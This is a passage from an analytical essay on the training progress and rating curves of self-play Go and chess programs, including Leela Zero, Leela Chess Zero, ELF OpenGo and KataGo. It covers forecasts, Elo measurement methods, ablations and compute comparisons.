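*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* says that bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of the run. The January pause was much shorter. On 3 January a forum member started the thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) because no new network had passed since New Year. A much stronger one passed the same day. Nobody in the thread credited a change to the program, so the pause looks like a gap between promotions that ended by itself.

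By late April the project had moved to 15 blocks of width 192. ELF beat the network promoted on 25 April by 980 games to 18, and Leela Zero began to add ELF's self-play games to its own training data. The project promoted four networks in the eleven days to 2 May and six in the next seven days. A participant in *LZ's progression* confirmed that the sharp upturn on the graph came with the ELF games. But at about the same time, the project also changed its temperature setting, which controls the randomness of moves in self-play. Either change could have caused the upturn, and the matches against ELF suggest that its first part was mostly inflation.

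The move to 20 blocks was harder to judge while it was happening. In June a volunteer trained a 20-block network on the existing games, and Pascutto considered it no stronger than the 15-block one. A later part of *Leela Zero progress thread* reports that the switch brought no immediate gain, but stronger networks followed. A commenter in *LZ's progression* had pointed out in August that a larger network may need many more games before it performs well. An early trial can therefore make a larger network look useless shortly before it restarts progress.

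The project later trained a 40-block network on games from both Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF, and used that network's games to speed up the 20-block series. By then, the curve combined the results of several networks, and some of the training games came from ELF instead of the volunteers, so it can't show how far one network would have improved by self-play alone.

### Forecasts by contributors and onlookers

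Most of the forecasts made during the run were too pessimistic, but one was far too optimistic.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 10 to 80 volunteers, and 20 to 170 years | About 500 volunteers; a claim of superhuman strength within seven months |
| January 2018 | The 5-block network will eventually stall | The project had moved to 15 blocks by late April |
| 10 May 2018 | Leela Zero could pass ELF in three to four weeks | ELF still won 86% of games on 3 June |
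| June 2018 | Network 148 will be the last | Network 157 existed by mid-August, and the series passed 225 |
| June 2018 | 532 more days to catch AlphaGo Zero | Nobody could test it |

Vargo made the forecast about ELF. He reasoned that Leela Zero had gained almost as much in the previous three weeks as it still needed, but he calculated that gain from the chained results. His own match five days later showed a gain of about 220 points in 26 days. At that pace, Leela Zero would have needed eight weeks, until early July, to close the 484-point gap, so a single direct match before the forecast would have corrected most of his error.

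The two June forecasts came from a participant in *Leela Zero progress thread* who thought the project was dying. He used the matches against ELF, the better method, to calculate that Leela Zero was gaining about four real points a day. He divided the graph's rating by three and subtracted 430 to put Leela Zero at 3,370, and assumed AlphaGo Zero was at 5,500. With AlphaGo Zero's published rating of 5,185, his method gives about 450 days to catch up instead of 532. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so no one could check when, or whether, Leela Zero caught up.

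He argued that network 148 would be the last because he thought a 15-block network could never catch ELF, which had 20 blocks. He may have been right that 15 blocks were too few, since the networks that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* found to be well above ELF came late in the series, which ended at 40 blocks. But he saw no 20-block network ready to take over and treated this as the end of the project, even though Pascutto had said in October 2017 that he could move to a larger network if progress flattened.

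A later participant misread the horizontal axis of DeepMind's chart as millions of games and estimated that Leela Zero, which had played 11.4 million, was close to AlphaGo Master. Someone else pointed out that the axis shows days. At its average pace, AlphaGo Zero would have played 11.4 million games by about day 16, and it passed AlphaGo Master on day 21. By number of games alone, the estimate was therefore only a little high, although Leela Zero had played many of its games with much smaller networks.

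### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero accepted every new network, including weaker ones, so its rating curve could fall. The rating still came from games between its own networks. One participant in *LCZero* (2018) called this rating useless for comparing networks 50 to 70 versions apart. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes a stretch of about 300 networks in which the self-play rating fell a lot while results against other chess programs stayed level or improved. The decline on the public graph therefore probably did not reflect a real loss of strength.

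Training ran into real trouble in May 2018, when the ratings began to swing widely, starting with network 253. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) says the likely cause was oversampling, or training on the same positions too often. That month, a member of the forum thread *Lczero stalled in progress?* (2018) also reported a bug that had affected training and made the program refuse to capture an undefended queen. The developers went back to an earlier network and deleted the affected games. Forum members said that this removed 4 million games, about a quarter of the total, and that the number of connected computers had fallen from over 600 to about 200. One predicted that the project would fail "quite soon".

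Leela Chess Zero won the fifteenth season of TCEC, a major computer chess championship, by beating Stockfish in the final. The Chess Programming Wiki dates the project's announcement of the win to 28 May 2019. That was more than 16 months after the first release, or about 3,000 times as long as AlphaZero's four hours, though the Stockfish of 2019 was stronger than the version AlphaZero had faced. In a forecast from April 2018, volunteers needed about a year to match AlphaZero's training, and the championship came 13 months after that forecast.

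Hardware explains only part of the delay. The Leela Chess Zero blog equates one of DeepMind's TPUs with about ten GTX 1080 Ti cards, while Pascutto equates it with four high-end cards. At the higher rate, AlphaZero's four hours of training would take about 23 years on one card, or six weeks on 200 cards. Many volunteers had slower cards, and in mid-2018 the developers were still working on an engine that one contributor expected to be ten times faster. The developers also had to find their own settings and fix their own bugs.

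AlphaZero's training curve would have been a poor guide to when Leela Chess Zero would win its championship. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after about 19 million games. Leela Chess Zero had played about 15 million by early June 2018 and was adding some 5 million a month, so a forecaster who counted games would have expected it to match Stockfish within weeks. It won the championship almost a year later.

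In a later run, the developers decided in advance to cut the learning rate only three times. A contributor explained in *How to follow test20 experiment* that during earlier runs people had demanded a cut whenever the self-play rating moved. He expected faster progress after the first cut, at around 11 million games, and warned against giving up before then. Anyone who knew the schedule could allow for this speed-up when predicting the curve. The cuts made on demand in earlier runs would have been much harder to predict.

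### What the slow pace made visible

Observers of Leela Zero had months of warning as it improved. It was playing at amateur 4-dan level on a Go server by early January 2018, less than two months after the start, and beating strong professionals by about March or April. Pascutto claimed superhuman strength in May. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, went from grasping the fundamentals to passing AlphaGo Lee in 17 hours. Leela Zero's observers also had time to download a network, play it against a fixed opponent and correct a forecast before the run was over.

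The slower pace also made ordinary noise look like failure. Pascutto estimated that the volunteers were several hundred times slower than AlphaZero's 5,000 chips. If the ratio was 300, a three-day pause in Leela Zero's progress corresponds to less than 15 minutes of DeepMind's training, which would hardly show on a chart measured in hours. People who watched every day saw more ratings, but the program trained very little from one day to the next.

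Multiplying AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run by the same ratio of 300 gives a simple forecast of 14 months for the total time. KataGo's author, David Wu, wrote in the blog version of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that Leela Zero took more than a year to reach top levels. The agreement is partly luck, because the 13-day Go run that DeepMind published later would have given a forecast of almost 11 years, and because Leela Zero had help from ELF.

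Forecasts based on hardware had worked before. In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, Pascutto recalls that in 1989 Feng-hsiung Hsu plotted the speed of chess computers against their strength to predict what it would take to beat the world champion, and later beat the champion with Deep Blue. For Leela Zero, such a forecast would also have needed the number of volunteers, which Pascutto's own estimate got wrong.

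## ELF OpenGo, 2018 to 2019: an upward trend with large swings

ELF OpenGo is the Go program from Facebook's AI research group that served as a fixed opponent for Leela Zero. The first network beat top professionals in 2018, but its developers had changed the code during training and could not repeat the run. They then trained a new network from random play. Facebook (2019) released that network with 1,500 checkpoints and the 20 million games used to train it. The new network grew stronger over sixteen days, but its strength fluctuated far more than DeepMind's charts would suggest.

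### Sixteen days on 2,000 GPUs

Tian and colleagues used 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight more to update the network, which had 20 blocks, like the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. They followed AlphaZero in always using the latest network, without promotion matches, and AlphaGo Zero in running 1,600 simulations per move. Twice they stopped the training and restarted it at a tenth of the learning rate. The days in this table assume an even pace:

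| Learning rate | Training steps | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 to 500,000 | 0 to 5.3 | Agreement with human moves levelled off near step 125,000; strength fell between steps 300,000 and 400,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 to 1 million | 5.3 to 10.7 | The network drew level with the first one near the end |
| 0.0001 | 1 million to 1.5 million | 10.7 to 16 | It finished with about 60% wins against the first one |

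The project's web page, also by Tian and colleagues, gives 15 days instead of 16. The run used about 88 device-years of self-play. Each GPU made roughly one move a second, so 20 million games in 16 days implies about 138 moves per game, which is realistic. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that KataGo later needed about 50 times less computation.

Tian and colleagues date superhuman strength to day 9, after about 49 device-years. At an even pace, the network would have completed about 840,000 steps by then, but it drew level with the first network only near step 1 million, which would fall between day 10 and day 11. The pace may have varied, or the team may have counted the network as superhuman slightly before it drew level. The team didn't test the new network against the professionals who had lost to the first one, but inferred that it was superhuman because it was stronger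 than the first.

### The prototypes and the professionals

The team calls its first network the prototype. To measure the second run, they played its checkpoints against the prototype and two weaker variants. Prototype-α played at roughly the level of an advanced amateur, and prototype-β at roughly the level of a typical professional. Early checkpoints that would lose every game to the prototype could still win some against prototype-α.

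*Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported that the program had won all 14 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The record later reached 20 to 0, with five games each against Kim Ji-seok (ranked third), Shin Jin-seo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). The program took about 50 seconds per move, while its opponents had unlimited time and incentives to win. The longest game lasted over six hours.

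A player who wins 86% of games will win twenty in a row about one time in twenty, so the record is good evidence of a lead of at least about 300 Elo points. According to PyTorch's *Releases*, the project's release notes, a weaker early version won the first two games using a quarter of the search.

The prototype ran about 80,000 simulations per move against the professionals, but in the tests of the second run both sides normally ran 1,600. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the simulations added about 200 points, and 80,000 is 5.6 doublings more than 1,600. If that rate held throughout, the prototype in the training chart was about 1,100 points weaker than the program the professionals faced. The 20 to 0 record alone therefore doesn't show that a checkpoint matching the prototype at 1,600 simulations was superhuman at that setting. Tian's slides report a 27 to 0 record against Taiwanese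 professionals at 2,000 simulations, which is better evidence of strength at 1,600, although they don't identify the players or the network version.

Facebook also had to correct its first result against Leela Zero. Tian and Zitnick originally reported 200 wins and no losses, then found that their setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. With equal time, the score was 198 to 2, which corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points. The 980 to 18 result from the larger set of games corresponds to a lead of about 700.

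### Even at a million steps

The new network improved against all three opponents during training. It won about half its games against the prototype after roughly 1 million steps and about 60% at the end. Tian and colleagues also report "significant variance" in its strength. They were surprised that the swings did not shrink when they cut the learning rate, since a lower rate changes the network less at each step and should make neighbouring checkpoints more alike.

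Some of the variation must come from the limited number of games in each match. A 50% score over 100 games has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or 70 Elo points, and over 400 games the margin is about half that. The team doesn't give the number of games for each point on the chart. Cutting the learning rate wouldn't reduce this sampling error, so noise would produce the result that surprised the team, which was that the swings didn't shrink after the cut. But the swings also appeared against weaker opponents, where noise is smaller once the network wins nearly every game, so at least some of the changes in strength were probably real.

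The swings were large compared with the progress late in the run. Going from a 50% to a 60% win rate is a gain of 70 Elo points, and it took the last 500,000 steps, or more than five days on 2,000 GPUs. At 200 points per doubling of search, running 27% more simulations per move would have gained as much. A checkpoint 70 points below the trend near the end would have been about as strong as a typical one from five days earlier. One checkpoint could be stronger than the prototype and the next weaker, so it is hard to say on which day the network passed it.

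The team compared checkpoints with one another, chose the one from step 1.29 million as its final model, and estimated that it was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. A lead of that size implies a score of 70% against the prototype, but the curve ends at 60%. The network may have weakened over the last 210,000 steps. Luck may also have inflated the estimate, as it does when a project keeps only the networks that win.

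The network matched the prototype's strength at about the same step as the second cut in its learning rate. AlphaZero also passed Stockfish at the second cut in its schedule, and Elmo shortly after the first. Three cases don't prove that the cuts caused these results, but they give forecasters another reason to ask for the learning-rate schedule.

### A decline missing from the chained rating

Tian and colleagues also calculated a chained rating from checkpoints taken every 50,000 steps, and it rose almost throughout training. When they rated the same checkpoints by applying Nash averaging to the results of a round-robin tournament, the rating fell between steps 300,000 and 400,000.

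*Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Nash averaging, starts with a table of how often each player beats each other player. If player *i* beats player *j* with probability *p*, the entry in the table is

$$A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

This is zero for an even match, positive if *i* is the favourite and negative if *j* is. Imagine two managers who each choose a player from the table, or a random mix of players, hoping that their choice will beat the other's. The method finds the mix **q** that no other choice can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, it takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each player's rating is then its average result against that mix:

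$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,q_j$$

If one checkpoint beats all the others, the mix consists entirely of that checkpoint, and every rating depends on results against it. A chained rating instead compares each checkpoint only with its neighbour. In a hypothetical example, the checkpoint at step 350,000 beats the one at 300,000 in 52% of games, and the one at 400,000 beats the one at 350,000 by the same margin. The chained rating rises by 28 points from step 300,000 to step 400,000. But if the checkpoint at 300,000 wins 10% of its games against the best checkpoint of the run and the one at 400,000 wins 6%, the rating based on those games falls by 96 points.

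A full tournament takes many more games than playing each checkpoint only against the next. Sampling the run of 1.5 million steps every 50,000 steps gives 30 checkpoints, which require 29 matches in a chain and 435 in a round robin. The extra matches allow the method to detect a loss of strength against checkpoints from distant points in training.

Nash averaging also handles near-duplicates well, which is useful because a training run saves many similar checkpoints. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives the example of three players, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so no player is better than the others. Adding a second copy of C makes B look strongest in a plain average, because B easily beats both copies. Nash averaging divides C's share of the mix between the copies, and all the ratings stay at zero.

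With Nash averaging, a small change in the results can abruptly change which players belong to the mix, and therefore the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises the method for sometimes judging programs on only a few tasks when much more data is available. In a training run, the best late checkpoint would beat the early ones nearly every time, so the early checkpoints' ratings would depend on a few lucky wins. Nash averaging is therefore better suited to finding a dip among checkpoints of similar strength than to measuring the first rise from random play.

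The team also chained matches between checkpoints 25,000 steps apart, and the total Elo gain was higher than with checkpoints 50,000 steps apart. One reason is that the Elo formula is nonlinear, so noisy match results can inflate the estimated lead. If a checkpoint's true score against its predecessor is 80%, its lead is 241 points. Two noisy matches that give 70% and 90% average out to 80%, but their Elo leads average 264 points. A chain with more links adds up more of these errors. The effect is small when neighbouring checkpoints are nearly equal in strength, as they usually are late in a run, so the denser chain's total may also be higher because some checkpoints learned to exploit their immediate predecessors.

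### Human moves, endgames and ladders

The team measured several skills separately, and they did not develop in step with playing strength.

The ELF OpenGo team compared the network's preferred moves with those in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. Agreement levelled off at about 46% near step 125,000, less than a tenth of the way through the run, or on the second day if training ran at an even pace. Anyone judging the network's skill by this measure would have concluded that it had almost finished learning, but it needed about nine more days to catch up with the prototype.

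The network learned moves 61 to 120 at nearly the same rate as moves 121 to 180, although Tian and colleagues had expected it to learn the end of the game first. The only definite information in self-play is the final result, and a random network can use it only in the last few moves, so they expected knowledge to spread backwards from there towards the opening. The first 60 moves lagged, which the team traced to the network overestimating White's chances early in training. As a result, Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. The system corrected for this by drawing equally on games won by Black and by White. The paper describes the trend of learning from the end backwards as weak, but Facebook's announcement presents it as a general feature of the program.

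The network had the most trouble with ladders, long capturing sequences whose success can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. AlphaGo Zero had also been late to learn them. The team collected 100 ladder positions from games on an online server for Go programs, made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection, and counted how often each checkpoint chose a losing move. The error rate fluctuated widely. It generally fell while the learning rate was fixed, rose after each cut to the learning rate, and then fell again. The network still made mistakes late in the run, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced but did not eliminate them.

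Facebook suggests that the network learns ladders by brute force, needing extra training for each additional length, whereas a human learns the pattern from a few examples. Tree search helps little because it has to find every correct move in a long sequence. If it has a 90% chance of picking each correct move, it will follow a 30-move ladder to the end only about 4% of the time.

Tian explains that the program could be superhuman despite this weakness because it plays other moves that avoid ladders. But in the forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, Uberdude attributes one of Leela Zero's 18 wins to a ladder that ELF OpenGo misread. The program's estimate of its winning chances also dropped suddenly in some of the games against professionals, who gained an advantage but could not keep it.

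The ladder results show that a rising rating is weak evidence about any particular skill. The network became stronger overall across the two learning rate cuts, but each cut temporarily made it worse at ladders.

### The months before the nine days

The nine days to superhuman strength began only after the team had a working system. Tian and Zitnick write that the project started in early 2018. A timeline in Tian's slides lists a stage called "Amateur level", then "Model takes off", then the prototype's matches with professionals in April. These stages took about four months in total, or roughly a month each. The next stage, "Reproduce our own progress!", seems to have lasted until about October.

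An observer in early 2018 would have had weeks of warning between ELF OpenGo's amateur play and its matches with professionals. But the slides give no ratings for those weeks, and the number of GPUs playing games varied between 300 and 2,000, so we can't turn the dates into a training curve.

The cause of the take-off is also uncertain. The prototype mixed AlphaGo Zero's training method with AlphaZero's, and the developers changed the code while it was learning. At some point they switched to a faster way of producing games. They also report an error that reduced the weight of move prediction in the training loss to 1/362. With this error, the network still reached amateur dan level (about 2 dan, according to Tian), but then improved extremely slowly. Neither the paper nor the slides connect the error with the "Amateur level" stage. But fixing such an error would cause a sudden improvement,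 and someone who saw only the ratings might have taken the plateau for the limit of the method.

The team could not train the finished prototype again because no single version of the code had produced it. They described the second run in enough detail for others to follow. Tian advises anyone attempting such a project to fix the random seeds and save the exact code version, the commands and the raw logs.

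### Twelve hours with each training method

Facebook's researchers also compared AlphaZero's way of organising training with AlphaGo Zero's. They trained small networks, with 5 blocks of width 64, from scratch for 12 hours by each method. The network trained in AlphaZero's way won their match 100 to 0. Tian's slides give the training time for the same result as a day.

The team attributes the AlphaZero method's better result to faster self-play. Under the AlphaGo Zero method, the system discarded unfinished games whenever it adopted a new network, and training could not continue until it had played enough new ones. Under the AlphaZero method, games in progress switched to the newest network at the next move, which let Facebook's hardware produce over five times as many games in the same time.

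Facebook lost an unusual amount of time to waiting. Each GPU played 32 games at once to use its capacity well, so a single game took about an hour, while a new checkpoint appeared every 10 to 15 minutes. DeepMind's chips made a move in 0.4 seconds, so a 200-move game would take only 80 seconds. The match shows that changing how machines share their work can greatly affect strength after a fixed number of hours. It doesn't show that the network learned more from one of AlphaZero's games than from one of AlphaGo Zero's. A comparison after equal numbers of games might have been much closer.

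### Why AlphaZero's curves look smoother

Part of the contrast with DeepMind's charts comes from the vertical axis. A swing from a 40% to a 60% score is 141 Elo points. That covers a fifth of the height of a win-rate chart, but less than 3% of a chart that spans 5,000 Elo points. AlphaZero could have had swings as large as ELF OpenGo's, and readers would not have noticed them on its chart.

DeepMind's rating method would also have reduced the noise. It calculated ratings from a tournament, so each checkpoint's rating combined results against several opponents. The rating program, BayesElo, also pulls unusual results towards the others. AlphaZero searched far more in rated games, where it had a full second per move, than in training. Extra search can compensate for a network's temporary blind spots, as it partly did with ELF OpenGo's ladders.

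The low number of games per training step may also have contributed to the swings. Facebook's run produced 13, compared with 30 in AlphaZero's first Go run and 200 in its second. Tian and colleagues found that a ratio well below 10 harmed training, probably because the network memorised its games. A low ratio can't be the whole explanation, since AlphaGo Zero produced only 7 games per step and DeepMind described its progress as smooth. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from eight rotated and reflected versions of each position, and it used promotion matches to reject bad checkpoints.

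Facebook's system also differed from AlphaZero in that several successive networks usually played parts of the same game. In AlphaZero's first Go run, a game took about half a minute and a new checkpoint appeared roughly every three minutes, so most games used a single network from start to finish. The Facebook team found that mixing networks within a game had a mild effect.

The axis and the rating method are probably enough to explain most of the visible contrast, because they would make even identical runs look different. They can't explain the changes in ladder play, which the team measured the same way throughout. Someone could settle much of the question by rating Facebook's released checkpoints in a tournament with one second per move and plotting them on a scale of several thousand Elo points. If the curve then looked as smooth as AlphaZero's, the contrast between the curves would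 need no further explanation.

### How the run does on the three tests

The run passes only the smoothness test, and only over long stretches. The network became stronger against all three opponents over hundreds of thousands of steps. But its strength varied erratically from one checkpoint to the next, and the round-robin tournament showed a decline that lasted about 100,000 steps, or roughly a day.

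ELF OpenGo provides little evidence on whether repeated runs agree. DeepMind had reported close agreement between AlphaZero runs, but Facebook published only one complete run. Its prototype also became very strong, but it had a narrower network and a different training history, so it is weak evidence of how closely two runs with the same setup would match. Tian calls the method "quite stable" because it often worked despite mistakes in the code. But in one of his examples, where the positions in each training batch were too similar, training worked a third of the time, so the same method could either learn or fail under those conditions.

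The published results also suggest that a forecast from early checkpoints would have failed. At step 400,000, tournament ratings would probably have shown that the network had been getting weaker for a day. Extrapolating from the recent checkpoints would have given no reason to expect it to match a superhuman program 600,000 steps later. The first cut in the learning rate was still 100,000 steps away. Tian and colleagues later judged that 250,000 steps at each learning rate would have produced similar strength, which suggests that the second half of each stage added little. An observer during that half could easily have mistaken a pause for the end of progress.

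Knowing the schedule would have helped a forecaster with the first two cuts but not with the third. The team continued training to 2 million steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, but the network hardly improved and became unstable. A forecaster would reasonably have expected another gain, because the network had improved in each of the three earlier stages. Tian and colleagues suspect that successive networks had become nearly identical and were producing games with too little variety. They suggest storing more games when the learning rate is this low, but did not report a run that tried it.

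## KataGo, 2019 to 2026: the same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu developed with support from the trading firm Jane Street. In June 2019 it overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs of the same model, so most of the reduction in compute must have come from the method.

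Wu also did shorter training runs, each leaving out one technique, to see how much that technique contributed. He then did a longer run and published its ratings over 157 days of training. Those ratings allow a more direct test of early forecasts than DeepMind's charts do.

### Nineteen days on 28 GPUs

The 19-day run was Wu's second serious attempt. According to KataGo's project page, the first lasted seven days in February 2019, used up to 35 GPUs and ended "just barely superhuman". The second run had better settings and passed the first after three and a half days.

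The network grew as it learned. In this table, the cost of evaluating a position follows the rule of blocks times width squared, and the ratings are for the last network of each size, on a scale with an arbitrary zero:

| Days | Blocks | Width | Cost per evaluation (final network = 1) | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.75 | 6 | 96 | 0.04 | −1,146 |
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 10 | 128 | 0.13 | −476 |
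| 1.75 to 7.5 | 15 | 192 | 0.42 | 327 |
| 7.5 to 19 | 20 | 256 | 1 | 908 |

While one network played the games, KataGo trained the next larger one on the same data and switched to it once its average loss had caught up. The larger network therefore did not have to start again from random play.

KataGo played 4.2 million games, a fifth as many as ELF OpenGo. Wu kept the learning rate constant for most of the run, then cut it tenfold at about day 17.5 to maximize the final network's strength. The published ratings don't show how much of the last stage's 581-point gain came from that cut.

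The early ratings would have given a rough forecast of the superhuman milestone. KataGo gained 670 points between day 0.75 and day 1.75, or 548 per doubling of training time. It passed the February network on day 3.5, when its rating was about −94, assuming the rating rose evenly in log time between days 1.75 and 7.5. A forecaster on day 1.75 who assumed a continued gain of 548 points per doubling would have expected KataGo to reach −94 on day 2.8, about 16 hours too early, when the actual wait was 42 hours. The forecast also requires the February network's rating, which Wu could measure because he still had the network.

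### One scale for three programs

To rate KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF on a common scale, Wu took roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from number 30 to 225 and ran about 45 games between each pair fewer than 35 versions apart. KataGo's checkpoints then played against these networks, and ELF's final network played against both programs. The ratings come from about 21,000 games, with 1,600 simulations per move.

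Wu chose opponents in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the expected chance of winning. This value is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one side has a 99% chance of winning, so a checkpoint played an equal opponent about 25 times as often as one that mismatched. This concentrates the games where the results give the most information about strength.

The horizontal axis shows self-play computation on a logarithmic scale, with evaluations weighted by network size. For ELF, Wu multiplied the number of moves by 1,600 simulations and subtracted 20% for positions that the search had already evaluated. His estimate for Leela Zero is rougher because some of its data was no longer online.

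*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF's computation and a tenth of Leela Zero's to reach the same strength. An inflated rating scale would not change these ratios much, because they compare the computation that different programs needed to reach the same rating.

The comparison with Leela Zero probably understates KataGo's advantage. Leela Zero's last networks had 40 blocks, and rating them at equal simulations ignores the extra computation they need in play. Leela Zero also learned from some of ELF's games, and Wu did not count the compute used to generate them. The comparison with ELF is more reliable because both final networks have 20 blocks. KataGo won between 239 and 254 of 400 games against ELF in each of three matches at different time settings, so it was slightly stronger and also took less compute to train.

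### What each technique saved

To measure his techniques, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, with one component removed, and rated their checkpoints in about 147,000 games. The factor in this table is how much longer training takes to reach the same rating without the component:

| Component removed | Rating after equal computation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
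| Mixing full and fast searches | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced simulations and pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

KataGo mixes full and fast searches because its network's two outputs benefit from different uses of the same computation. Each game gives the win estimate only one result to learn from, so it learns best from many quick games, while the move probabilities learn better from full searches. KataGo at first used 600 simulations for a quarter of its moves and 100 for the rest, an average of 225, and trained only on the positions with full searches. Compared with 600 simulations for every move, this produces 2.7 times as many games and two-thirds as many fully searched positions from the same computation.

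The second technique helps the search discover moves that the network underrates. AlphaZero added random noise to the network's move probabilities for this purpose, but a good move may look bad after one simulation, and the search then ignores it. KataGo gives any move it has tried at least this many simulations:

$$n = \sqrt{2PN}$$

*P* is the move's probability after adding the noise, and *N* is the number of simulations so far. A move with a 2% probability gets about five simulations in a search of 600. Most such moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra simulations before the network learns from the search.

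Global pooling changes the network itself. An ordinary convolutional layer combines each point with its neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the board. A pooling layer calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and passes them to every point. This helps in ko fights, for example, where the best local move depends on threats elsewhere.

The other two additions give the network more to predict during training. The first is the opponent's next move, which KataGo never uses when it plays. The second, which had the largest measured effect, is the final score and the owner of each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where it went wrong, but the errors in its ownership predictions are concentrated in that corner.

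Finally, KataGo receives some information about Go that AlphaZero had to learn, including which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. ELF OpenGo never fully learned to read ladders. Wu classes these inputs, along with the ownership and score predictions, as specific to Go. Their factors multiply to about 2.6, compared with 3.6 for the four general techniques.

### From a factor of 9 to a factor of 50

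Multiplying all six factors gives about 9.1, which leaves a factor of 5.5 to explain. The product is an estimate because Wu removed the components only one at a time. Two techniques that solve the same problem would save less compute together than the product of their factors, while techniques that make each other more effective would save more.

Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more effective when the two-day runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

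Growing the network during training probably explains another part of the saving. ELF used 20 blocks from the start, whereas every run in Wu's comparison began with 6. If a GPU's speed follows the rule for network compute, playing all of KataGo's games with the 20-block network would have taken 51 days instead of 19, or 2.7 times as long. The real saving was probably smaller, since small networks don't use a GPU fully and a larger network might have needed fewer games.

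KataGo also searched less than ELF, averaging 225 simulations per move at first and 400 after the second day. Wu tested only fixed limits from 100 to 600, so the factor of 1.37 doesn't measure the saving over ELF's setting.

The overall factor of 50 is better established than any explanation of it. Nobody has trained ELF's system with KataGo's changes added one by one, so it remains uncertain how much each change contributed.

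### What short runs missed

Global pooling, the forced simulations and the prediction of the opponent's reply had little effect early in Wu's runs but more later. After two days, global pooling was saving more than a third of the training time, but a developer who compared the curves after the first few hours might have dropped it as useless.

The two-day runs reached roughly the strength of a human professional, according to Wu, but even they may have been too short to show the full value of these techniques.

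One variant jumped in strength partway through training, when it moved to a larger network. It used 600 simulations for every move, so it produced fewer games for the same computation, and its small network overfitted to them. Wu had doubled the number of stored positions to prevent this. He suspects that the change only partly worked, and that this is why the jump was so large.

Anyone who fitted a line to the small network's ratings would have forecast too little progress. Knowing the date of the switch would have helped, but not enough to predict the size of the jump, because Wu describes a jump that large only for this variant.

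Wu's next long run, which began in December 2019, provides another example. It used better training methods but the same network sizes as the 19-day run, with 28 GPUs for its first two weeks. The project page gives ratings for both runs from the same pool of games:

| Day | June 2019 run | Later run | Later run's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1,146 | −1,184 | −38 |
| 1.75 | −476 | −280 | 196 |
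| 7.5 | 327 | 512 | 185 |

After 18 hours, the later run was slightly behind, by 38 points, though that gap may be noise. A day later it was far ahead, and it passed the earlier run's final network after only 12 to 14 days. A developer choosing between the two methods on the first day would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

### Chips, days and device-years

The projects covered so far used very different amounts of hardware. The device-years for AlphaZero and ELF count only the chips that played games, while those for KataGo's second row also include the GPUs that trained and tested its networks:

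| Run | Hardware for self-play | Wall-clock time | Device-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | Not published | 3 days | Unknown; 8 to 12 years of search time |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | Not published | 40 days | Unknown; about 12 times the shorter run |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2017 | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2018 | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers, typically 200 to 500 in 2018 | 39 months | 110 to 270 by May 2018; total unknown |
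| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days | 88, or 74 up to the chosen network |
| KataGo, 2019 | Up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 |
| KataGo, 2019 to 2020 | Up to 46 GPUs | 157 days | 18 |

A device-year is a rough unit here. Leela Zero's volunteers, for instance, had all kinds of graphics cards, many of them slower than the data-centre GPUs that Facebook and Wu used.

Wu gives a different figure for AlphaZero's Go run. He cites the 2018 paper but describes the run as 5,000 TPUs for several days, "totaling about 41 TPU-years". That total implies three days, which matches neither of the AlphaZero runs in the table. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run lasted three days, so he may have confused the two, but he doesn't show the calculation.

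The choice affects comparisons with DeepMind. KataGo used about a 29th of AlphaZero's computation by Wu's figure and about a 127th by the published length of the 2018 run. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so neither ratio is known to compare programs of equal strength. The choice doesn't affect the factor of 50, which Wu calculated from ELF.

KataGo reached "just barely superhuman" strength after about 0.26 device-years of training, or three and a half days on 27 GPUs. On 5,000 such GPUs, the same training would take less than half an hour if the work divided perfectly, but in practice dividing self-play training among so many GPUs wastes a lot of computation.

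### The same target on 8 GPUs and on 1,792

MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, tests more directly how extra chips affect training time. It measures how long each system takes to train a network to a fixed target quality. One of the benchmarks was Minigo, an open program modelled on AlphaGo.

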